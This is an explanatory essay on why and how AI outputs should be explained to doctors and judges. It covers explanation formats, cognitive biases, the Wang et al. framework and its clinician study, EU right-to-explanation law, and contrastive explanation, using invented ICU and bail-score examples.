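# How Human Reasoning Creates the Need for Explanations of AI in High-Consequence Decisions

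## AI advice, human judgment and the kinds of explanation

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to explain why an AI system gave an output, or how the system behaves in general. It is needed because many AI models are black boxes. People can see the inputs and outputs, but the steps in between are arithmetic that nobody can read as reasons. The problem is most serious when professionals such as doctors and judges use the output to make high-consequence decisions. They have limited attention, take mental shortcuts, and often trust a system more or less than it deserves. These tendencies lead to somewhat predictable errors, and an explanation with the right information might prevent some of them.

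It is unclear whether explanations prevent them. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey that dates from May 2022 but was published later, Ma (2024) wrote that successful examples were scarce in real applications. Ma suspected a gap between the purpose designers have for an explanation and how people interpret it.

### A doctor and a judge

Two invented cases illustrate the difficulty. In the first, a doctor is covering an intensive-care unit at three in the morning when a monitoring system flags a 71-year-old man, two days after bowel surgery, as at high risk of shock within six hours. (In shock, the circulation no longer carries enough oxygen to the organs.) His systolic blood pressure is 88 and his oxygen saturation is 87%, but he is awake and says he feels all right. The doctor, who has five other patients, can start treatment, order tests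 or wait.

In the second, a judge has ten minutes for a bail hearing. The defendant is 23 and faces a burglary charge. A risk assessment instrument, which scores a defendant's chance of reoffending or missing court, has given him 9 out of 10. American courts use instruments of this kind, such as the Public Safety Assessment. The judge can release him, release him on conditions, or hold him until trial.

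In both decisions, a mistake in either direction can do serious harm. The doctor can miss a patient who is about to collapse or give strong drugs to one who was fine. The judge can release someone who goes on to hurt somebody or jail someone who would have come back to court. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial among its reasons for classing certain AI tools for judges as high-risk. Much of the harm is also hard to undo. For example, a man who loses his job during six weeks in jail does not get it back if he is acquitted.

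Feedback on these decisions also comes late or never. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. If a doctor treats a patient and he stays stable, either the treatment worked or the alarm was false, and the chart may look the same in both cases. Yet the doctor who signs the order or the judge who signs the detention has to answer for the outcome at a review hearing, and can't pass that responsibility to the software.

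The AI system contributes a prediction, or sometimes a recommendation, but people make the decision. If the system predicts a 78% chance of shock, the doctor still has to decide whether to start a drug that has side effects. That depends on how bad the side effects are, what the patient wants, and what the doctor can see at the bedside that never reached the system. A court that receives a score of 9 must still work out how much risk the law allows it to accept for the sake of a defendant's liberty. Similarly, in one example from the European Commission's guidance on high-risk AI, software scores a young suspect's likelihood of reoffending, and the authorities consider the score alongside other information before they decide.

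The human decides whether to rely on the AI's advice in each case. She can err by following it when it is wrong (overreliance) or by rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence, makes overreliance more likely. An explanation is supposed to help her tell whether the advice is right.

### What an explanation can look like

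There is no single thing called "the explanation" of an AI output. The same alarm could come with any of these lines.

| Form | What the doctor might see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Low blood pressure +40 points, low oxygen saturation +26, from a unit average of 12 |
| Rule | If systolic pressure is below 95 and oxygen saturation is below 90%, then high risk |
| Counterfactual | With a systolic pressure of 100 instead of 88, the output would have been "moderate risk" |
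| Prototype | Typical shock case: pressure falling on the second day after abdominal surgery |
| Heatmap | The blood-pressure trace, with its last 40 minutes in red |
| Stated confidence | Probability of shock within six hours: 78% |
| Written rationale | "He is at high risk because his blood pressure and his oxygen saturation are both low." |

A feature attribution scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. One widely used method, SHAP, uses a calculation from game theory. Suppose the system uses only two readings. With no information about the patient, it outputs the unit average, 12%. It outputs 42% given only his blood pressure, 28% given only his oxygen saturation, and 78% given both. Blood pressure adds 30 points if it comes first (12 to 42) and 50 if it comes second (28 to 78), so its score is the average, 40. Oxygen saturation adds 16 points if it comes first and 36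 if it comes second, so its score is 26. The two scores sum to 66, the difference between 12 and 78. With more readings, the method averages over every order in which they could be added.

A heatmap shows attribution in colour. On a chest X-ray it would tint the pixels that most influenced the output; here it tints a stretch of the trace. Whether shown as a number or in colour, an attribution identifies which inputs mattered but not how the system used them. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls the first "attribute identity" and the second "attribute use". The +40 could come from a system that reacts to a single low reading or from one that reacts to an hour-long fall. A rule or a decision tree would show which, because it contains the thresholds.

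Counterfactuals also concern the thresholds, from the side of the individual patient. A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which input changes would have changed the output. The usual method, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sets out, searches for altered inputs *x′* that minimise

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *x* is the patient's real data, *f* the model, *y′* the output of interest (say, moderate risk) and *d* the cost of the changes. The first term penalises missing the target output, the second penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance between them. Without further limits the search can come back with something useless, such as an age of 40 instead of 71, so later versions restrict it to feasible changes or to ones that respect cause and effect. The restriction matters for the doctor. A drug that lifts the pressure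 to 100 would quiet the alarm without necessarily mending whatever made the pressure fall.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that no single method can satisfy certain combinations of desirable properties, and they distinguish five fundamentally different types of counterfactual. The counterfactual row of the table therefore covers several types of explanation. Contrastive explanations are closely related. They explain why one outcome occurred rather than a particular alternative, such as shock rather than simple dehydration. Ma points out that researchers often conflate counterfactual and contrastive explanations.

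A prototype is a typical past case that represents an outcome. Some systems also classify new cases by their resemblance to prototypes. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes ProtoPNet, which learns typical patches from its training images and compares each new image with them. Unlike the other kinds of explanation, a stated confidence gives no reason for the prediction. Ma still includes it because it helps people decide whether to rely on a prediction, and that seems right.

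The written rationale is the easiest kind of explanation to read and probably the easiest to be fooled by. *MetaExplainer* (2025), a system that answers users' questions with different types of explanation, includes a worked example about a diabetes prediction for a 55-year-old man. A separate program extracts rules that the model might have used, and a further stage turns those rules into fluent prose. The rules had a fidelity, a measure of how well they match the model, of 0.4, which a reader could not tell from the fluency of the prose. Faithfulness is the broader term for how well an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. People can read the workings of a small model, such as a short decision tree, directly, but explaining a large opaque model requires a second method that approximates it, and the approximation can be poor.

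All seven lines are local explanations, meaning they concern this patient tonight. Global explanations describe the whole system, including how accurate it is, what data it learned from, and which inputs matter most across all patients. The doctor may need global explanations more, but would find it hard to start reading them at three in the morning.

### Shortcuts, and thinking fast and slow

How she interprets any of these lines depends on how people reason under pressure. Instead of weighing everything, people use heuristics, which Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) define in *Heuristic decision making* as efficient mental processes that ignore part of the information. In this literature, a bias is an error that repeatedly goes in the same direction, and many biases come from using a heuristic in a situation that doesn't suit it.

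De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, describes a choice between two trays of marbles. One tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the other holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray gives a 10% chance of winning and the large tray 9%, yet people often choose the large tray because they go by the number of red marbles. That shortcut would give the right answer if both trays held the same number of white marbles.

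The popular explanation is the dual-process account. Fast, intuitive, effortless thinking ("System 1") proposes an answer, and slow, deliberate, effortful thinking ("System 2") may or may not check it. Because people avoid effort, the first answer often stands. Clinical educators use the same scheme, treating System 1 as pattern recognition and System 2 as hypothesis testing. Our doctor recognises that a patient looks like the last one who crashed and, if she has time, checks what else could explain the numbers. *XAI Framework of Reasoned Explanations*, a short guide to the framework that Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for matching explanations to habits of reasoning, lists the search for confirming evidence as one result of fast thinking. It also warns that careful thinking fails too if the tool is miscalibrated or the person lacks knowledge of the field.

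Heuristics often work well. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier reviewed research that included health care and legal institutions, and found that ignoring some information can make judgments more accurate than weighing and adding all of it, for instance when outcomes are hard to predict and samples are small. This suggests that more explanation is not always better.

Expert intuition can also be very good. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of neonatal intensive-care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did it. Interviewers went through specific incidents with them and identified a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

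The same article also describes evidence that statistical models can outperform human judgment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did better almost every time. In a later experiment, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments, and then tested both the clinicians and the models on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A model of this kind adds no knowledge to the clinician's, but it always gives the same answer for the same case, which a clinician may not.

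Kahneman spent his career studying flawed intuition and Klein studied skilled intuition, so they expected to disagree. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the environment has to be predictable enough, and the expert has to have had the chance to learn its regularities. The expert's confidence doesn't show whether the intuition is sound. The doctor meets these conditions better than the judge does. She sees patients deteriorate or recover within hours, though treatment makes it harder to learn from the outcome, while the judge may never hear what happened to most of the people she released.

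The two-system account is itself disputed. Critics object that speed, effort, awareness and control do not consistently group into two sets. *Dual Process Theory* notes that six such paired features have 64 possible combinations, of which a strict two-type theory allows only two. Pennycook and four other defenders replied in 2018 that modern versions need just one defining difference between the types. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh answered that such a theory would predict nothing, and quoted several of the defenders still listing the features together. De Neys disputes a different assumption, that people can reach some answers only by deliberating, and finds no solid evidence for it in logical, moral or cooperative reasoning. In *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic* (2023), Sherman and Klein accept that the idea is useful but deny that it describes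 behaviour accurately, a view that outsiders should probably share.

*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues that attributions and counterfactuals require System 2, that this effort drives non-experts back to uncritical shortcuts, and that prototypes are better because System 1 can take them in at a glance. The second claim is plausible, and experiments can test it. But assigning explanation formats to two separate systems relies on the part of dual-process theory that is in doubt. Judging by resemblance to a typical case is also one of the shortcuts that lead people astray, so prototypes could make that error more likely.

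### Wants, needs and rights

An explanation need, in this sense, is information a person must have about an AI output to use it well, whether or not she asks for it. The doctor may well say she wants a short reason, quickly, but need something she would never think to request. Perhaps the oxygen reading comes from a finger probe that works badly on cold hands, so that 26 of the 78 points rest on a bad sensor. Perhaps only four in ten of the patients fresh from surgery whom the system puts at 78% go on to develop shock. She might also ask for every input the system used and decide no better for having the list. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out what people want, but finding out what they need requires comparing the decisions they make with and without the information.

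The patient and the defendant have a different kind of claim to an explanation, because other people use the system's output to make decisions about them. European data protection law already requires that people affected by automated systems get "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from whoever deployed the system, covering the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

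The right covers only systems in the categories listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's examples include tools that criminal courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, so a defendant in an EU court could invoke the right against a score like our judge's. A patient could invoke it only if the hospital's system also falls into one of these categories.

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not among the exceptions in the amended timetable that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It is unclear what effect the right has between those dates.

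Even in its strongest form, the defendant's legal right to an explanation would serve a different purpose from an explanation for the judge. A court could meet the law's requirements by telling the defendant exactly what part the score played and which facts weighed against him, even if the judge had decided without knowing how many people with a score of 9 return to court when released.

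## How a pattern of reasoning becomes a need for explanation

It seems obvious that a judge who sees a score of 9 needs to know how many people with that score come back to court. Researchers have chosen many explanations of AI because their usefulness seemed similarly obvious. *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) is an attempt to derive the choice of explanations from research on how people reason.

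Wang and colleagues objected that computer scientists could already produce short rules, attribution scores, prototypes and charts, but seldom gave a reason for choosing one over another or for thinking that a doctor could use it. Some researchers had written guidelines from their own experience, which recommended properties such as faithfulness without establishing why users would care about them. Others had asked users what they wanted to know and sorted the answers into taxonomies, though the studies behind these were limited. Several more, including Klein, who studied skilled intuition, had summarised the relevant psychology and philosophy for designers. Wang and colleagues thought it was still unclear how to use those summaries to design a screen that helps with a particular decision.

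The complaint still applies. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) observes that most work still goes into new methods, taxonomies and ways to compare methods, although a good explanation depends on the context. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) states its main finding in its title.

### The four modules

The first of the framework's four modules covers how people should reason. People look for explanations when something differs from what they expected, either to narrow down the causes or to learn to predict future cases. To do this, they can reason from premises to a conclusion (deduction), from observations to a generalisation (induction), from an observation to its most likely explanation (abduction), or from one case to a similar one (analogy), as lawyers do with precedents. Doctors also learn the hypothetico-deductive method, in which they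 form a hypothesis, work out what else should be true if it holds, and look for findings that would refute it.

The second module sorts the techniques AI uses to generate explanations by the kind of reasoning they support. Prototypes, for example, support analogy, and probabilities help people consider how common a hypothesis is when weighing it. Wang and colleagues also break explanations into elements, such as input values, attributions, thresholds and past cases. Explanations that look different, such as a heatmap and a bar chart of attributions, can contain the same elements.

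The third module describes how people actually reason, including their errors. It relies on the dual-process account, and whether there are two systems is disputed. That dispute probably matters less than it seems to, because a pathway only needs an error that recurs, whatever its cause. Wang and colleagues took four such errors from a review of decision making in intensive care by Lighthall and a co-author, and noted that psychologists have named more than 50 heuristics. They added a fifth problem, trust in a tool that is less accurate than its user believes.

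The fourth module covers how explanations could reduce these errors. Lighthall's review had already listed remedies, but as advice for doctors to remember from their training. Wang and colleagues proposed showing the advice on the screen instead, where it would act as a "crutch".

| Pattern | Likely error | Advice to doctors | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by resemblance | Diagnosing what the patient looks like when another condition fits better | Compare with typical cases, and be suspicious if none matches well | Prototypes for each diagnosis, with their differences from this patient |
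| Availability (judging frequency by what comes to mind) | Overestimating memorable or unusual conditions | Look up the base rate | How common each diagnosis is in the data |
| Anchoring on a first impression | Settling on a diagnosis too early | Imagine that the diagnosis proved wrong, and ask why | Attributions for several diagnoses, counterfactual rules, what-if tests |
| Searching for confirming evidence | Collecting redundant support for a wrong diagnosis | Try to disprove the diagnosis | Findings before predictions, plus base rates |

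For misplaced trust, they proposed showing the system's inputs and how certain it is.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework leaves out accountability and the detection of biased models. It can therefore help a judge who uses a score, but it is of little use to a defendant who wants to know whether the score was fair.

### One pathway, step by step

The search for confirming evidence shows how a pattern of reasoning becomes a need for explanation. Suppose the intensive-care doctor sees the low blood pressure and suspects an infection. Ideally, she would work out what else an infection should cause, such as a fever, and then look for results that count against an infection.

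Fast thinking can interfere at this point. The doctor's first guess feels right, so she orders tests that would support it and stops when one does. The likely error is treating an infection while the patient bleeds internally. Research by Patel and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that expert doctors tend to reason forwards from findings to a diagnosis, while novices tend to guess a diagnosis and work backwards to findings that match it.

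On this account, she needs information that she did not select to fit her guess. This includes the findings before anyone attaches a diagnosis to them, and how common the competing diagnoses are. The proposed display puts the input attributions ahead of the predicted diagnosis. It could show them as a sorted list or as a tornado plot, a bar chart with the longest bars at the top.

The last step has a problem, because a doctor who sees a list of attributions for shock can already tell that the system is evaluating shock as a possible diagnosis. She would have to see only the raw readings to avoid learning the system's assessment.

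Linking a pattern of reasoning to a particular kind of explanation involves three claims, and each requires different evidence. The first is that people reason in a certain way, for example that doctors search for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Psychologists can establish this without involving AI. The second is that people who reason this way need information they are missing. Showing this requires comparing decisions made with and without that information. The third is that a particular explanation, such as a findings-first display, meets the need. Testing this requires real displays, including some where the AI is wrong.

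Wang and colleagues had good evidence for some of the patterns, but connected them to explanations by argument. A companion paper, *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019), describes how the same team built the framework. The team started from an existing review of explanation techniques, considered which theories of reasoning would justify the need for them, and also searched for gaps. Still, anyone who starts with the available techniques and looks for reasons to want them is likely to find some, and may overlook a need that no technique yet meets.

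Designers are supposed to work in the other direction, from the user to the technique:

1. Find out what the users are trying to work out and which biases affect them, from published research, from watching them work, or by designing with them.
2. Follow the pathways from those goals and biases to explanations that might help.
3. Combine the chosen explanations in one interface.

For a bail court, this would mean observing hearings before drawing any charts. But the procedure ends when the interface is finished, with no step to check whether people make fewer mistakes using it.

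### Fourteen clinicians and a working model

To test the framework, Wang and colleagues built a diagnostic aid for intensive care. They used MIMIC-III, a database of real intensive-care records, because clinicians might be confused by invented patients whose vital signs fitted no disease. They calculated seven statistics for each of 17 vital signs over seven time windows in each patient's first 24 hours, which gave 833 features (17 × 7 × 7).

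They trained a gradient-boosted tree model on these. This kind of model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. The model estimated a separate risk for each diagnosis, so one patient could score high for a heart attack, diabetes with complications and shock at once.

The dashboard plotted the patient's readings over time and listed the predicted risks. It also gave SHAP attributions, counterfactual rules from a method called LORE, and a sensitivity analysis for what-if questions. The team collapsed most explanations from 833 features to the 17 vital signs so that a doctor could read the chart, but this hides some of the timing. Five clinical collaborators tried early versions.

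The team then recruited 14 other clinicians from the internal medicine department of a local hospital. They were 24 to 29 years old and had worked for 2.9 years on average, with 2.1 months on rotation in intensive care. Two were senior residents, one was a medical officer, and the rest were residents. Each sat with at least two researchers for about 30 minutes, learned how to read the dashboard, and diagnosed one or two patients the team had selected. The clinicians thought aloud and used as much of the dashboard as they liked, though the researchers sometimes prompted them to consider a particular explanation. Three team members later sorted the notes into themes.

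Most of the clinicians avoided the AI's predicted diagnosis, and generally its explanations too, until they had their own hypothesis. One began with the vital signs and attributions to get his own list of possible diagnoses "instead of being influenced by system prediction". Wang and colleagues write that the clinicians were cautious because they did not yet trust the system's accuracy and knew that depending on it could bias them.

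The exception was a clinician who had seen the system get his first case right. On his second case, he looked at the predicted diagnoses first and then the attributions, and made a mistake.

Once they had a hypothesis, the others used the system to look for alternatives. If a predicted risk was higher than they expected, they went back to the readings that might be responsible. Some looked for attributions that were unusually large or did not match their own idea of what should matter. One clinician found counterfactuals useful for ranking possible diagnoses, even though nobody can change a patient's history. But the counterfactual rules were long, and some clinicians found them tedious. Another skimmed them for anything unexpected.

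Three clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs, whatever the diagnosis had been. The framework had suggested ranking such cases by a similarity score, but the clinicians did not trust the basis of the score and preferred to compare the readings themselves. They also wanted base rates for patients with the same demographics or symptoms, rather than for the whole dataset, as the framework had proposed. One said that prevalence would give her a common cause to rule out but would not settle the diagnosis.

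One clinician saw attributions in which systolic and diastolic blood pressure pushed the predicted risk of a heart attack in opposite directions, and took this for a contradiction. A model can do this without malfunctioning, but doctors think of the two pressures together, so they wanted the display to group related readings or show how they interact.

Above all, the clinicians went back to source data, asking for case notes, physical examinations and recordings such as ECGs, even where the model had not used them. One said she couldn't diagnose from vital signs without the patient's context, so she would not really trust the system.

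### What the sessions can and cannot show

The sessions are useful evidence of what clinicians say they need. A designer working only from the framework might have built a similarity score and a base rate for the whole database, and talking to a doctor for half an hour would have revealed the problem with both.

The sessions cannot show that explanations reduce errors, because no control group diagnosed the same patients without them. The clinician who went wrong after starting from the predictions was one person on one case, which may have been harder. Wang and colleagues also considered wrong predictions and wrong explanations beyond the scope of a first exploration. Overreliance causes harm in those cases, so explanations are most needed there.

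The participants and setting also limit the result. Most of the participants were junior doctors, and the framework assumes that novices and experts reason differently. They saw one patient at a time with two or more researchers watching, which would make most people careful. A doctor working alone at night might read the prediction first because it is quickest. If the clinicians were cautious because they didn't trust the system, their caution may also fade as the system proves right. One clinician did change his approach after a single correct prediction, but this is weak evidence.

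Clinicians can also be mistaken about what they need. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) applies a psychological theory of information-seeking to explainable AI. It describes people who seek explanations that cannot improve their decisions, avoid explanations that reveal uncomfortable truths, and dismiss still others because they wrongly believe they already understand the system. A clinician who asks for more raw data might need it or might only want reassurance, and a think-aloud session will not always show which.

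A later study, *Explanation Ontology in Action* (Chari et al., 2020), supports part of the result. Chari and colleagues interviewed a panel of experts, then took clinicians through a prototype for a complicated case of type 2 diabetes. They too found that clinicians seek different explanations in different situations. For instance, the prototype used contrastive explanations to help choose between drugs, and traced a recommendation back to the treatment guideline to show why the system suggested it. But this is further evidence of what clinicians ask for and does not establish the effect on errors. Chari and colleagues also object that the framework is not machine-readable, which makes it hard to reuse in software. They propose a formal vocabulary that links users' questions to types of explanation and lists the components each type requires.

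### Where a pathway can break

A pattern of reasoning does not always create a need for explanation. The pattern may be absent in the people who use the system, or it may be harmless, since heuristics often work well. People may also err for some reason other than missing information. If a doctor knows that a condition is rare but forgets this under pressure, she may need a reminder or help from a colleague, and a longer explanation could make things worse.

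Later failures involve the system and the explanation. Bove, Laugel and colleagues argue in *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) that an explanation succeeds only if the prediction is accurate, the explanation is faithful and addresses the user's need, and the user understands it and can use it. Even faithful explanations can conflict. SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution method, make different assumptions, so they can rank the same inputs differently for the same prediction. A doctor who sees both rankings may reject the system or pick the ranking she prefers.

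An explanation can also contradict what an expert already knows. Bove and colleagues point out that this may lead her to doubt a correct prediction or help her find a fault in the model. She can't tell from her surprise alone which has happened.

The 14 clinicians looked for alternative hypotheses in their sessions, but largely through predicted risks, attributions and raw readings. The dashboard already offered counterfactual rules, which some of them found tedious. They could need alternatives without needing them in the form that theory recommends. It is therefore too simple to cite the sessions as an example of a mismatch in format, in which doctors wanted alternative hypotheses, such as counterfactuals, and got attributions.

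In the last step, the person interprets the explanation, and the same reasoning habits that created the need for it can distort that interpretation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) and *CoAX* (2026), later papers from the group behind the framework, try to simulate this step with cognitive models.

Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022) examined the problem in *How cognitive biases affect XAI-Assisted decision-making*, a systematic review of 37 papers from a corpus of 285. Brand (2023), in a summary of the review under the same title, reports that it covered work since 2008 and identified 53 biases. Bertrand and colleagues found four relations between biases and explanations:

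- Biases affect how people design explanations. People tend to treat explaining as a conversation, for example, so designers favour interactive tools.
- They can distort user studies. Participants' preferences and background knowledge colour their verdicts, and they may fail to notice that something on the screen has changed.
- Explanations can reduce some biases. The main example in Brand's summary is excessive optimism about an algorithm before people use it, which explanations can temper.
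- Explanations can make other biases worse. Checking one takes effort, and people may respond by relying on the AI too much or too little, or by misapplying the explanation.

Wang and colleagues' framework focuses on reducing bias, but they warn that poorly designed explanations could strengthen people's tendency to look for confirming evidence. The review gives more reason to take that warning seriously. A list of attributions meant to make the doctor consider alternatives could instead give her more support for her first guess. User studies can also produce distorted evidence, because clinicians who are asked which explanations they like may choose the ones that feel most convincing.

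Bertrand and colleagues often prefer to call biases "explanatory heuristics", since some are ordinary ways in which people explain things rather than defects. Their review shows where biases have appeared in research on explainable AI, but not how often each one leads to a bad decision, which a designer would need to know to decide which to address first.

*Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* reports preliminary results from a larger, preregistered review of experiments with human participants, which included 229 full texts out of 26,290 records. It concludes that the evidence is too fragmented to determine whether explanations work in general, or which types work across contexts. Many of the experiments tested members of the public on decisions that experts make in practice.

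## What people ask for when they ask why

Psychologists and philosophers have studied how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017) surveyed over 250 publications on the subject in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and thought this research should guide explainable AI.

### What makes people ask

People ask why when they are surprised, so a judge who has read the file and expects a medium score will ask why the score is 9. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers of AI products for *Questioning the AI* (2020), which reports that explanations matter most when an output is unexpected, unfamiliar or disagreeable, and that people want more evidence than a score alone. This evidence is second-hand, since the designers were describing their users.

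People also ask about events that don't surprise them, if the events are serious enough. An intensive-care doctor wants to know what usually precedes shock even when none of her patients is in shock, because she has to catch the next case early. The psychologist Fritz Heider argued that people seek explanations to build a stable model they can use to predict and control events. A doctor with this aim needs to know which signs to watch for across many patients, whereas a judge surprised by a defendant's score of 9 needs to know about that one defendant.

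Surprise is a poor guide to when people need an explanation. If a judge and the software make the same mistake, the software's score matches her expectation, so she has no reason to ask about it.

### What people accept as an answer

Miller's main finding is that explanations are contrastive. When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened rather than something else they had in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

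The foil can also be another person or another time. A defence lawyer might ask why her client scored 9 when the previous defendant scored 5, or why her client scores 9 now when he scored 5 last year. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguished these types, deny that every why-question has a foil. They think people sometimes ask because they are curious how a fact came about, and that people mostly ask for contrasts when something surprises them. This view seems right, and it covers most of the questions a judge would ask about a score.

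People also expect only one or two causes, even when there are dozens. Hilton and Slugoski argue that this is because people pick out the abnormal conditions. The Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986 because of both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but oxygen is present at every shuttle launch, so people cite the seals.

The causes people select also depend on whose side they take. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car, and completed a sentence beginning "If only". Those who imagined being Jones's family tended to imagine changing whatever was unusual about his trip, such as an unfamiliar route home, while those who imagined being the teenager's family more often changed something the teenager had done. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could likewise draw different short explanations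 from the same list of attributions, so a designer who shortens the list for them could favour one side.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people also consider an explanation more believable if it cites fewer causes and accounts for more observations. But they don't always prefer fewer causes. Miller recounts a study in which Leddo and colleagues asked people why Fred went to a restaurant. People rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than either half alone, although two things can't be more likely together than either is by itself. How good an explanation seems is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it is true, and people can even be satisfied by one that explains nothing.

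Miller adds that statistics are unsatisfying explanations unless they come with a cause. If the judge is told that "most people with this record miss court," she will still wonder why they do. But in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), participants rated information about uncertainty as more important for decision support than for other uses of AI, and completeness as less important. The judge can use a probability to decide how far to rely on a score, even if it doesn't explain the score.

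### From ways of reasoning to questions

Deduction, induction and abduction lead to different questions. A judge who knows the instrument's rules can use deduction to work out what the score would be if one fact were different. With induction, she would ask what happened to earlier defendants who scored 9. With abduction, she would ask what could explain a score that surprises her.

Suppose a score of 9 surprises the judge because the file looks unremarkable. Perhaps she overlooked a missed court date, or the clerk attached another man's record, or the instrument gives too much weight to youth. Any of these would explain the score, so she needs evidence to tell them apart. A list of attributions could show her the missed date, but it would look the same if the record belonged to someone else.

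Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, points out that people who use AI to make decisions have two things to explain. A doctor using diagnostic software, for example, is trying to explain both the patient's symptoms and why the software gave its diagnosis. Most explainable AI helps explain the software's diagnosis, although the doctor's job is to explain the symptoms.

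In 2009, Lim and Dey used crowdsourced studies to collect the questions people ask about context-aware software, which responds to circumstances such as the user's location. The main questions are easy to adapt to a bail hearing.

| Query | The judge's version |
|---|---|
| What | What facts did the instrument use, and what score did it give? |
| Certainty | How sure is it? |
| Why | Why is he high risk? |
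| Why not | Why isn't he medium risk? |
| What if | What would he score if he had no job? |
| How to | What would have made him medium risk? |

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao and colleagues turned this approach into a question bank, a list of questions that users might ask about an AI system. They matched the questions to types of explanation and to algorithms that could produce them, so a designer can start from a user's question and look up a method. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) object that Liao and colleagues never showed that the methods answer the questions. The objection is fair, but the bank is still a good record of what people ask.

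### Three questions about one bail score

Suppose the instrument that gave the 23-year-old his score of 9 works by adding points. Everyone starts with 1 point. A total of 4 to 6 is medium risk, and 7 or more is high risk. The rules and averages here are invented.

| Item | His points | Average points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date in the last 24 months | 3 | 0.6 | +2.4 |
| Has another case pending | 2 | 0.6 | +1.4 |
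| Is under 25 | 2 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| Has an earlier conviction | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Has no job | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The attributions show why he was rated high risk. Because the points add up, each feature's SHAP score is his points for that feature minus the average. The scores sum to 5, the difference between his total of 9 and the average total of 4.

**Why high rather than medium?** This question requires a foil. Suppose the typical medium-risk defendant is also under 25 with a case pending, but has no job, conviction or missed court date. He scores 6. Subtracting his points from our defendant's, item by item, leaves +3 for the missed date, +1 for the conviction and −1 for the job. Our defendant is rated high rather than medium because he missed a court date and has a conviction, which outweigh his having a job. Age and the pending case came second and third in the list of attributions,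 but they don't appear in this answer because both men share them.

**What would have made it medium?** Answering this requires finding the smallest change that lowers the total to 6. If he missed the court date 23 months ago, missing it two months earlier would be enough, because the instrument would then not count it. Being 25 with no conviction would also be enough.

The list of attributions answers only the first question. It compares the defendant with the average defendant, but the judge may have had a different comparison in mind. She could not tell from the attributions that age has nothing to do with why he scored high rather than medium. They also don't show the 24-month cut-off, unless the item's label mentions it.

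The answers also suit different people. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* recommends attribution methods mainly for developers and auditors, and counterfactuals for auditors, professionals who act on the output and the people it affects. An auditor could use attributions from many cases to see whether age dominates the scores. The judge who expected a medium score needs the contrast. The defence lawyer would probably get the most from the counterfactual, because she can check the date and argue that two months should not decide whether her client goes to jail. The counterfactual is less useful to her client, who cannot change when he missed court.

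### Causes of the score and causes of missing court

The counterfactual about the date is a true causal statement about the software. On one common account of causation, which Miller calls interventionist, a cause is something that changes the effect when you intervene on it, and changing the date changes the score. But the date doesn't have the same effect on the defendant's behavior, because he doesn't become more likely to return to court on the day his last lapse turns 24 months old.

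Conversely, if he missed court because he couldn't afford the bus, a bus pass might bring him back next time but leave his score at 9. A judge choosing release conditions needs to know about such causes, but even a completely faithful explanation of the model cannot reveal them. To learn whether a bus pass helps, someone would have to compare how often similar defendants return to court with and without one.

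The gap can be wider in more complex models. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) grants that counterfactual explanations match Miller's account of everyday explanation, especially in being contrastive. But it argues that in deep neural networks they produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that alter the output but nothing a person would consider relevant.

### Do people need contrast?

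Most of the studies Miller reviews concern how people explain ordinary events to each other. They are good evidence that people think in contrasts, but they don't establish that AI users need contrastive explanations or make better decisions with them.

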